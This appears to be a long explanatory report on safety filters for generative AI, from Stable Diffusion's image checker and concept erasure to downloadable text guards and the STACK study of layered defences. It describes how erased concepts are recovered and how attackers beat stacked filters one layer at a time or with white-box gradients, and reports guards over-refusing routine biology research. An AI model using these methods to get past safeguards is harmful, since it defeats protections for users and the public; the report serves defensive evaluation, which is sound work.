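Hiding the phrases also made false positives hard to explain. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blanked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blanked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden phrases. An operator could see which stored vector had caused the block and raise its threshold, but would have to work out what the vector meant to know what other pictures the change would let through.

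Some operators wanted the filter but couldn't find out how to use it. In the programming forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2*, someone who ran a Twitter bot that posted pictures asked how to add the safety checker to the model's second version. It seemed to be off by default, and they had found no documentation for turning it on.

Rando and colleagues recommended that developers document their filters openly, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for reports. These measures would have helped the school developer and the owner of the Twitter bot, but they would not have stopped people who wanted images the filter blocked, because anyone running Stable Diffusion on their own computer could turn the filter off.

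A better safety checker would not have affected people who turned it off, because it receives each picture only after the generator has finished it. To affect those people, the developers had to change what the generator could draw.

### Filtering the training pictures

For version 2, later in 2022, the developers removed adult content from the training data with a detector made by LAION, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The detector scores each picture for how likely it is to be unsafe. The developers set the cut-off at 0.1, so even pictures with low scores could be excluded.

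Many users protested. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, replied that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model containing both sexual content and images of children. A model trained on both can combine them, even if no training picture did. Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data makes that combination much harder to produce, but the model can still draw a child at a birthday party.

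The strict cut-off also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users had to work harder to get good results when prompting for a person. Stability AI loosened the filter a few weeks later, as it explained in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the company trained it for 55,000 more steps with the cut-off at 0.1, then another 155,000 with it at 0.98. At 0.98 the filter excludes only pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly adult content, so a picture scoring 0.9 would be left out of the data for version 2 but could be used for version 2.1. Stability AI said that the looser filter still removed adult content, but gave no error rates.

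A mistake in this threshold is much harder to correct than one in an output filter. The correction to version 2 took 155,000 steps of further training and did not change the copies people had already downloaded.

Mostaque also noted that users could train version 2 on sexual pictures themselves. This takes suitable pictures, computing power and some skill, which is a real obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a determined group, since one member can do the work and share the result. Researchers have since measured how well filtering the training data holds up as a safeguard in language models.

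### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Data filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. In 2023 several research groups therefore tried concept erasure, which changes a finished model so that it no longer produces a particular style, object, person or kind of content.

One of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion, makes use of the way the model draws. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network looks at the unfinished picture $z$ and predicts which part of it is noise. It makes one prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon(z)$, and one with the prompt $c$, $\epsilon(z,c)$. The difference between them, $\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)$, shows how the prompt changes the prediction, and the program normally exaggerates this difference so that the picture fits the prompt better.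 To erase a concept, the method retrains the network to give a different prediction when the prompt names it:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z,c)=\epsilon(z)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)\big].$$

The minus sign reverses the direction, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. A request for a painting in the style of Van Gogh then steers the picture away from his style. The method's inventors described the erasure as permanent and hard to circumvent because it changes the weights, leaving no separate program for users to switch off.

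*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim on seven erasure methods, all the researchers could find for Stable Diffusion up to September 2023. They assumed an attacker who can read the weights but not change them, because retraining on pictures of the erased concept would bring it back too easily to be an interesting test. They searched for artificial inputs, corresponding to no ordinary word, that would make the unchanged model draw the concept again.

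One experiment used ten kinds of everyday object, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. A separate classifier recognised the requested object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures. The table gives the same measure after erasure and after the attack.

| Erasure method | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.2% | 60.1% |
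| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |

Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt steer image generation without changing the weights, so a user with the files could also stop using either method. The other five methods change the weights, yet the erased objects still reappeared in 40% to 60% of pictures. Pham and colleagues conclude that erasure works much like an input filter. The model no longer connects the word "church" with churches, but it can still draw one in response to other input.

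Pham and colleagues tested whether the search had recovered erased concepts from the model's weights or taught the model something new. They ran the same kind of search for concepts that probably weren't in Stable Diffusion's training data, and for a digit they had left out when training a small model on handwritten numbers. It worked much less well in both cases, so its success with erased concepts is good evidence that knowledge of them was still in the weights.

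The averages hide some exceptions. The attack recovered no recognisable churches and almost no chain saws from Forget-Me-Not. These failures don't show whether the objects were really gone or a better search could have found them.

Filtering the training data does better on the same check, since concepts missing from the data were harder to recover than concepts erased later. But the check covers only attackers who leave the weights unchanged. An attacker with full control can train the model on new pictures, and Pham and colleagues did not compare how much training a filtered model would need with how much a model with erased concepts would need.

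Later attacks have needed less access. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a prompt using only CLIP, without the image model. So a model with erased concepts may also be vulnerable on a company's server, even though users never see its weights.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The most serious misuse of these models is the production of child sexual abuse material. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The foundation also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, it cautions that its video count depends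 partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders who make this material still prefer open models, because they run on the offender's own computer without moderation. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. The half-year totals do not show which model produced each picture, so they cannot establish whether the filtering in Stable Diffusion 2 prevented any of this material. Offenders could in any case keep using version 1, which nobody could withdraw.

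*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that it is now a crime in Britain to modify an AI model so that it produces child sexual abuse material, or to pass such a model on. The foundation wants the law to also require companies to build systems that cannot produce this material. A good filter might come close to meeting that demand for a hosted service, but the developer of an open model would have to build the protection into the weights, which work on concept erasure suggests is difficult.

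### Open image and video models in 2025 and 2026

Black Forest Labs, co-founded by Robin Rombach, one of Stable Diffusion's lead developers, now combines all these approaches. It released FLUX.2 dev, an open-weight model for generating and editing pictures, in November 2025, and the smaller FLUX.2 klein models in January 2026. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images, and then trained the models further to suppress certain concepts. It also supplies filters, and asks websites and businesses that misuse its models to take them down.

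Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to test its five FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts designed to elicit abuse material or fake intimate pictures of real people. The models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The further training reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

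This is better evidence than Stability AI offered in 2022, and it matters for the many users who will never modify the model. But the tests measured how often prompts could get past the protections, and Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how well they resist removal by retraining. The company expects removal to be harder than with other models, which is plausible given the data filtering, but it has published no figure for the effort required.

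### Whom can a licence oblige to run a filter?

Stable Diffusion's first licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* more specifically requires users either to run filters against unlawful or infringing content, using the company's filters or their own, or to have the output reviewed for such content before distributing or displaying it. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give businesses that pay to run the models the same choice.

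NVIDIA shipped Cosmos 1.0, part of its family of open video models, with a guardrail model. The licence ends automatically if a user disables or weakens a guardrail contained in the model. The April version (NVIDIA, 2025) made no exception for users who wanted to install a better guardrail. Another version allows a replacement if it is substantially similar and suits the intended use. This exception matters to honest operators, who may know that the supplied filter misses something their users are likely to ask for.

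These duties work best against a business that offers the model to customers, because the licensor can find it, inspect its service and sue it. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, warns that the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they have filters. Under the licence, users who fail to install a required filter must also cover the company's losses from legal claims, which gives a business with money to lose a good reason to comply. If it does, its customers are in the copy-only situation and can't switch the filter off.

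A private user accepts the licence by downloading the model, so the duty formally applies to them too. But if they drop the filter and skip the review, Black Forest Labs has no practical way to find out. The breach automatically ends their licence and they must stop using the model, but the copy on their computer still works. Losing the licence is unlikely to deter someone making abuse material, who already risks prison.

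The duty to use a filter weakens further when copies pass from person to person. Anyone who shares a FLUX model must include the licence, which Black Forest Labs grants directly to the recipient. A recipient whose copy arrives without those terms may never learn that a filter is required. A person shown in a fake intimate picture can't enforce the duty, because the licence gives no rights to third parties. That person would have to rely on other laws or persuade the company to act.

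The duty also doesn't cover the smallest FLUX.2 klein models, which have 4 billion weights. Black Forest Labs released them under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not require a filter. The company expects its klein models to be the most widely run on people's own computers, and reports that they had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests.

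## Downloadable text filters, from Llama Guard to Shieldstral

Stable Diffusion's safety checker could judge each picture on its own by comparing it with 17 stored phrases. A text filter often needs more context, because "Yes, you can double the dose" may be harmless after a question about vitamin C but dangerous after one about painkillers. Developers therefore build guard models from language models, which can process a whole conversation. Since late 2023, several companies have released guard models that anyone can download.

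### How a language model becomes a filter

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, set the pattern for later filters. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) trained the smallest version of the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, to label conversations. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, lists the categories that apply. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under criminal planning.

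A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A filter needs only two of these probabilities. Write $p_u$ for the probability that the answer starts with "unsafe" and $p_s$ for the probability that it starts with "safe". Then the score is

$$s=\frac{p_u}{p_u+p_s}.$$

Suppose $p_u=0.27$ and $p_s=0.63$, with the remaining 0.10 spread over words that aren't valid answers. The score is $0.27/0.90=0.3$. With a threshold of 0.5 the message goes through, but a service for children might choose 0.2 and block it. An operator who ignores the score and takes the likelier word as the verdict is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. (Inan and colleagues use $p_u$ itself as the score, which makes little difference when the two words take up nearly all the probability.)

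Training Llama Guard took little computing power. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the company trained the model on three quarters of them, using one machine with eight graphics processors. The examples covered some subjects thinly, and the testers classed only 89 of the prompts as suicide or self-harm.

Inan and colleagues also wanted operators to be able to change the list of categories. For some training examples they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the model to judge by the list in front of it. This worked to a degree. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with a few worked examples added. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. (The measure summarises performance over all thresholds,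 and 1 is perfect.)

Meta acknowledged several weaknesses in Llama Guard. It had trained the model on English examples and could not promise adequate results in other languages. The model's ability to classify messages was limited by its training, and hostile instructions inside a message might change the result. If someone used the model as a chatbot, it might produce unsafe text, because Meta had not trained it to be safe in conversation.

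### Fixed categories and their limits

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, trained it to take one written principle at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates it. A full check takes six questions, one for each kind of harm, and the highest score decides the result. Google used 10,500 training examples, most written by language models and each labelled by three people. Google warns that ShieldGemma may be too strict and advises operators to adjust the threshold for their own use.

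Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights and supports 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine safety categories, including copyright violation and politically sensitive topics, and about 1.19 million training examples. The guard labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". To find controversial examples, the Qwen team trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixes of safe and unsafe text, then marked the examples on which the two disagreed. Operators decide whether to block controversial text.

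One version of Qwen3Guard checks a chatbot's answer token by token as the chatbot writes it. An ordinary guard waits for the complete answer, so a user watching the text appear may read the harmful part before the guard checks it. In a test on 813 answers, the streaming version first flagged harm in the same sentence as human annotators did about 86% of the time. It was about two points less accurate overall because it has to decide before seeing the rest of the answer.

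A fixed list suits an operator who agrees with the developer about what is harmful. But a cybersecurity company and a mental-health service may want opposite verdicts on the same message, and changing what a guard has learned usually requires retraining it.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in October 2025 in two sizes of roughly 20 and 120 billion weights. The model receives the operator's written policy along with the text to be checked, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A gaming forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating, or a shop could use it to find reviews that look fake. In March 2026 OpenAI also published ready-made policies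 for services used by teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

The reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and in some areas runs small, fast classifiers first to select what Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a platform with one serious, stable problem may do better to train its own classifier.

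OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test. Each test item came with several policies, and the model had to be right about all of them, which lowers the scores. If there were five policies and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning, OpenAI's much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2%.

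Operators can read the reasoning to see how the model reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy.

Mistral, a French company, released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. It has 3 billion weights and, like gpt-oss-safeguard, takes its policy from the prompt, but it doesn't write out its reasoning. The operator supplies some context, the text or picture to check, and a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" Shieldstral answers with a single token, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" give a score as above. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* advises operators to ask about one policy at a time, so checking ten policies takes ten runs. One broad question about whether the text is unsafe needs only one run, but the answer doesn't show which policy the text broke.

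Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shieldstral* how they trained such a small model to follow unfamiliar policies. They paired each harmful text with two closely related questions, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". A text about a kidnapping, for instance, should get "no" if the question is about physical violence, even though the text is harmful. The model has to use the question, because a model that only recognised unpleasant text would give both questions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

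Shieldstral's training set has about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million with pictures. This is nearly 4,000 times Llama Guard's total, but the ratio overstates the difference because one text can appear many times with different questions and wordings. Mistral says the labels still contain errors and bias, that reliability varies by language and subject, and that encoded text or very long documents can make the model less reliable.

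| Guard model | Released | Billions of weights | What the operator can set | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 7 | The list of categories, within limits | Safe or unsafe, and the categories |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 | The principle and the threshold | A yes-or-no score |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | Whether to block controversial text | One of three labels, and a category |
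| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 20 or 120 | The whole policy | Reasoning and a verdict |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3 | The question and the threshold | A yes-or-no score |

The boundary between fixed and adaptable guards is not clear. Calvi and colleagues count ShieldGemma as adaptable because an operator can rewrite its principles, but they do not count Llama Guard 4, a later 12-billion-weight version of Meta's model. The drawback of full adaptability is that the operator becomes responsible for gaps in the policy. SingGuard, another guard of this type, may still label a risk "safe" if the active policy leaves it out (*SingGuard*, 2026).

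### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers mostly compare guards by their F1 score on public benchmarks, which are collections of labelled prompts and answers. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of blocked texts that really are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful texts that the filter blocks:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

By this measure, Shieldstral averages 84.9% on text, the same as the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has nearly seven times as many weights. On Mistral's own test of unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard leads by 94.1% to 91.3%. Shieldstral is much weaker on prompts from RTP-LX, a benchmark in 28 languages, where it scores 70.3% to gpt-oss-safeguard's 83.9%.

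An F1 score depends on how much of the test set is harmful. The filter in the earlier example of a million daily messages caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest. Its F1 would be 97% on a test set that was half harmful, but only 16% on the service itself, where one message in a thousand was harmful.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful. In the Qwen team's results, with controversial text counted as unsafe, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.4% on Aegis, a strict benchmark, but 68.9% on ToxicChat, which is more permissive. With controversial text counted as safe, the scores become 76.0% and 82.8%. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0% over seven English sets of prompts, using whichever setting did better on each. An operator has to pick one setting without having the correct labels. Using either setting throughout gives an average of about 86%,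 slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older rival.

Google similarly reported ShieldGemma's F1 at the threshold that worked best on each test. The version with 9 billion weights scored 69.4% on ToxicChat that way, but 62.4% when Mistral later tested it with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

Sometimes a low score mainly reflects a difference in policy. On the Qwen team's own set of Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6% in its strict mode and Llama Guard 4 scores 18.9%. Meta built Llama Guard 4 around a different list of harms, so an operator in Europe can learn very little from the gap about which one to install.

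A guard's training data may also include benchmark test samples, or something much like them, because developers train on public safety datasets and the benchmarks are public too. Mistral kept its test samples out of Shieldstral's training data, but it chose the final version of the model partly by its results on a validation set from one of the benchmarks. That is normal practice, but it makes the published score a better guide to performance on that benchmark than on new input from users.

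### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to measure the difference by running ten downloadable guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. The table shows the share of prompts that each of six guards classified correctly. The last two rows, included for comparison, are calculated from the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each set.

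| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion weights | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| *A filter that allows everything* | 38% | 7% |
| *A filter that blocks everything* | 62% | 93% |

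Young reads the drop from the first column to the second as a failure to generalise, perhaps because the guards had trained on the public prompts. But more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful, so any guard that tends to let prompts through will score worse on the new set.

This explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3's drop. Judging by Young's totals, it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so it performed poorly but did not fail to generalise. Qwen3Guard's drop is real. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, a gap far larger than the margin of error of about eight points.

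The cause is less certain. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove that any guard had trained on the test prompts, and the new prompts may have been harder. They also reflect one researcher's idea of what would fool a filter. Some are hard to call harmful without knowing who is asking. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a real supplier might also ask.

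Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and IBM's older Granite Guardian has the smallest drop. It would still be a poor filter, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's guard, Nemotron, did so in 14%. Meta had warned about this kind of misuse with Llama Guard, but here it happened while the guards were supposed to be filtering.

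### Seventy-three biology tasks

A few days after Mistral released Shieldstral, the biology company LatchBio tested it and five other open guards on its own benchmark. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports results on 73 tasks, of which 40 were routine research and 33 were threats written by testers, such as disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to evade checks on synthetic DNA orders. Each guard judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

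Llama Guard 4 did best, with 58% correct. It caught 76% of the threats but also refused 55% of the routine work. A filter that allowed everything would have scored 55%. LatchBio puts Nemotron last at about 28%, but its other figures for Nemotron, 88% of routine tasks accepted and 9% of threats caught, imply a score of about 52%.

Shieldstral tended to rate routine tasks as more dangerous than threats, with average scores of 0.072 for routine tasks and 0.005 for threats. With an average that low, none of the 33 threats can have been blocked at the usual threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold didn't help much, since even the most aggressive setting caught only 24% of the threats while refusing more than half of the routine tasks. Mistral describes the scores as calibrated, which may be true for the kinds of text in its benchmarks but was not true here.

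The guards' mistakes suggest they were responding to alarming words. Five of the six refused a project on modifying mosquitoes to control malaria, and four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. The categories they assigned often made no sense. Qwen3Guard labeled the malaria project as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats.

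In at least two thirds of its runs, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard mentioned that research could have both good and bad uses, but it classified the threats as non-violating in 84% of runs. In one case it classified a disguised threat as ordinary crop research without doing the analysis that would have exposed it. Recognising a concealed pathogen takes knowledge of biology that a written policy can't supply, even if the policy tells the model to look for one.

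These results are a reason for caution about relying on a general-purpose guard for biosecurity, but they don't support a ranking. With 73 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the guards were not designed for specialist biology, four of the six could not accept a biosecurity policy, and all of them had to read long genetic sequences that don't resemble conversation. LatchBio also tested only filters on incoming requests. Its title goes further than the test supports, because a request that passes the filter must still get a useful and correct answer from a model.

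### Why publish a filter at all?

Meta released Llama Guard's weights in 2023 because the moderation tools then available ran on other companies' servers, enforced fixed policies and did not let users retrain them. An operator with the weights can adapt the filter to its own problem. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only a fifth of ToxicChat's training examples to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them.

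A small forum or game studio usually can't afford to build its own safety filter. ROOST, a nonprofit with $27 million in funding, develops open-source safety tools for platforms that lack access to commercial ones, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. It worked with OpenAI for months on gpt-oss-safeguard, testing the model and helping write the documentation. It also set up a community where operators can compare results. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, argues that organisations deserve to "freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

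Operators who want to keep users' messages on their own machines can run a published filter locally. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that Mistral does not host Shieldstral, so running it locally is the only option. The model fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small organisation can afford.

The two independent tests are a good argument for publishing guards. LatchBio had earlier measured refusals by closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but could not tell whether a filter or some other safeguard had caused them. Young left out commercial moderation tools because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. With open guards, both could examine the filter alone, and anyone who doubts their figures can rerun the same models.

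Attackers can run these filters too, which is a greater risk for small platforms than for OpenAI. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard implements the same approach as its Safety Reasoner, whereas ROOST's announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025), describes it as a moderation model already used in important products. On OpenAI's internal test, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the larger published model scored 46.3%. Attackers who want to get past OpenAI's own filters can therefore practise only on a similar model, while a small platform that installs the published model unchanged gives its attackers an exact copy. The STACK experiment examined this second risk with a service protected by public filters.

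## The STACK experiment: a service protected by public filters

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a service protected by public filters and then tried to break it. Most of the team work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, or at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

### A defence built from open parts

The service relied on defence in depth, so a harmful request had to get past several safeguards in a row. *Layered AI defenses have holes*, the team's plain-language account, lists the usual three: a filter on incoming requests, a model trained to refuse, and a filter on the answers. Engineers compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models in a similar way.

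The model was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. Write $q$ for a request, $m(q)$ for the model's answer, $f$ for a filter's score and $t$ for its threshold. The user sees the answer only if

$$f_{\text{in}}(q)<t_{\text{in}}\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{out}}(m(q))<t_{\text{out}} ,$$

and otherwise gets an empty reply. The output filter reads the answer without the request, so wording that fools the input filter doesn't reach it directly.

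All the filters were smaller than Qwen3-14B, since operators want quick, cheap checks. The researchers set the thresholds so that each version of the defence refused 15% of harmless requests, or about 8% per filter if the two filters' errors are independent. Few operators of real services could accept turning away so many honest users, so the test favoured the defence.

### A trained guard and a prompted one

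The team tried several published guards, including ShieldGemma, which Google made by further training its language model Gemma 2. They also made their own filter by giving the ordinary Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights written instructions and a few worked examples.

McKenzie and colleagues used two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313, on subjects from illegal goods to disinformation, and many of them could have an innocent purpose. ClearHarm contains requests, such as those about weapons, that a model cannot answer helpfully without giving out information that could cause severe harm. Three published attacks reworded or altered each request, without adapting to the filters. An attack counted as successful if another language model rated the answer to any of its repeated attempts as maximally harmful. The table gives the reported success rates.

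| Requests | Attack | No filters | ShieldGemma | Prompted Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Persuasive rewording | 65% | 24% | 12% |
| StrongREJECT | Disguise as another task | 76% | 2% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | Random variations | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| ClearHarm | Persuasive rewording | 99% | 13% | 0% |
| ClearHarm | Disguise as another task | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| ClearHarm | Random variations | 62% | 1% | 0% |

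Without filters, two of the attacks succeeded on practically every ClearHarm request, so nearly all the protection against them came from the filters rather than the model's own refusals. ShieldGemma was the best of the purpose-built guards against persuasive rewording, an attack that got 84% of the ClearHarm requests past Llama Guard 4.

The prompted Gemma 2 beat ShieldGemma although nobody had trained it as a filter. One reason may be that it was instructed to judge whether a text would help someone cause harm, which is very close to what ClearHarm tests, while Google trained ShieldGemma on a wider range of offences, including hate speech. The result suggests that an operator worried about weapons could try a well-written prompt before installing a specialised guard. It is weaker evidence about filters for harassment or hate speech.

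### Attacking one layer at a time

The zeros in the last column came from attacks not designed for a layered defence. When the team attacked the prompted Gemma 2 defence one layer at a time, they succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. An attack developed on other public filters, with no access to the target, succeeded on 33%.

The 71% comes from the best of four versions. That version required the attacker to know which layer had blocked each failed attempt, but not to see any scores or weights. The filters still had some effect, because the changes that got a request past them also made the model's answers less useful.

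The 33% test did involve a little access to the target, because the researchers saved time by checking candidates against its individual filters and picking the most promising. They expect that an attacker could choose candidates by trying them on the whole service, but they did not test this. On the other hand, they had practised on filters that used a different language model and much simpler instructions than the target's. Neither figure applies to an operator who installs a public filter unchanged. That operator's attackers would have an exact copy, including its scores and gradients, so they would know more than the attackers in either test.

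The attack developed on other filters took 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 507 for the staged attack. But McKenzie and colleagues say it would not have worked against an output filter that checks the answer while the model is writing it, which some commercial services use. Their models were also probably much smaller than commercial ones, and they tested only English requests. However, the team also found ways past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately, so the weakness isn't confined to small open models.

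### Products and sums

Suppose a service has three layers, each of which misses 5% of harmful attempts. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same attempt with a probability of $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. An attacker who tries at random and learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs 8,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can test each layer separately needs about 20 attempts per layer. With $p_i$ for the miss rate of layer $i$, the two costs are

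$$\frac{1}{p_1p_2p_3}=8{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}+\frac{1}{p_3}=60 .$$

A combination lock has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right number, because a thief can then set the dials one by one. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality raises the number of attempts needed to 160,000 if an attacker must beat all the layers at once, but only to 80 if the attacker can beat them one at a time.

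Adding up the effort needed to beat each layer slightly underestimates the total in practice, because tricks for different layers can interfere with one another, as they did in the STACK test. Even so, the attacker's total effort was much closer to the sum of those efforts than to their product.

Layers can also disappoint against attackers who test nothing separately, because their errors are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two layers both miss the same input as

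$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. Take two layers that each miss 5%. Independent layers would both miss 0.25% of attempts. With a correlation of 0.3 they would both miss 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. Using filters from different companies may not help much, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

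Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked each one using knowledge of how it worked. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model reduced this to 3% and another safeguard to 65%, while the other five made no measurable difference. An operator using all seven would therefore have relied almost entirely on the guard model. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

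The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. Two separate runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests, and just as consistently. Much of the overlap therefore arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Choosing a more unusual filter would do little to reduce that part of the overlap.

Wrongly blocked messages do add up across layers. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless messages can together block almost 3%. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, all seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, far more than the 60% estimated from the layers' separate rates. Such tests use many harmless requests that look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

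### AI agents as testers

An attacker with an exact copy of a filter can use its gradients as well as its verdicts. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly modified known white-box attacks and got up to 80% of 40 held-out queries past the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The best earlier method got 47.5% past it.

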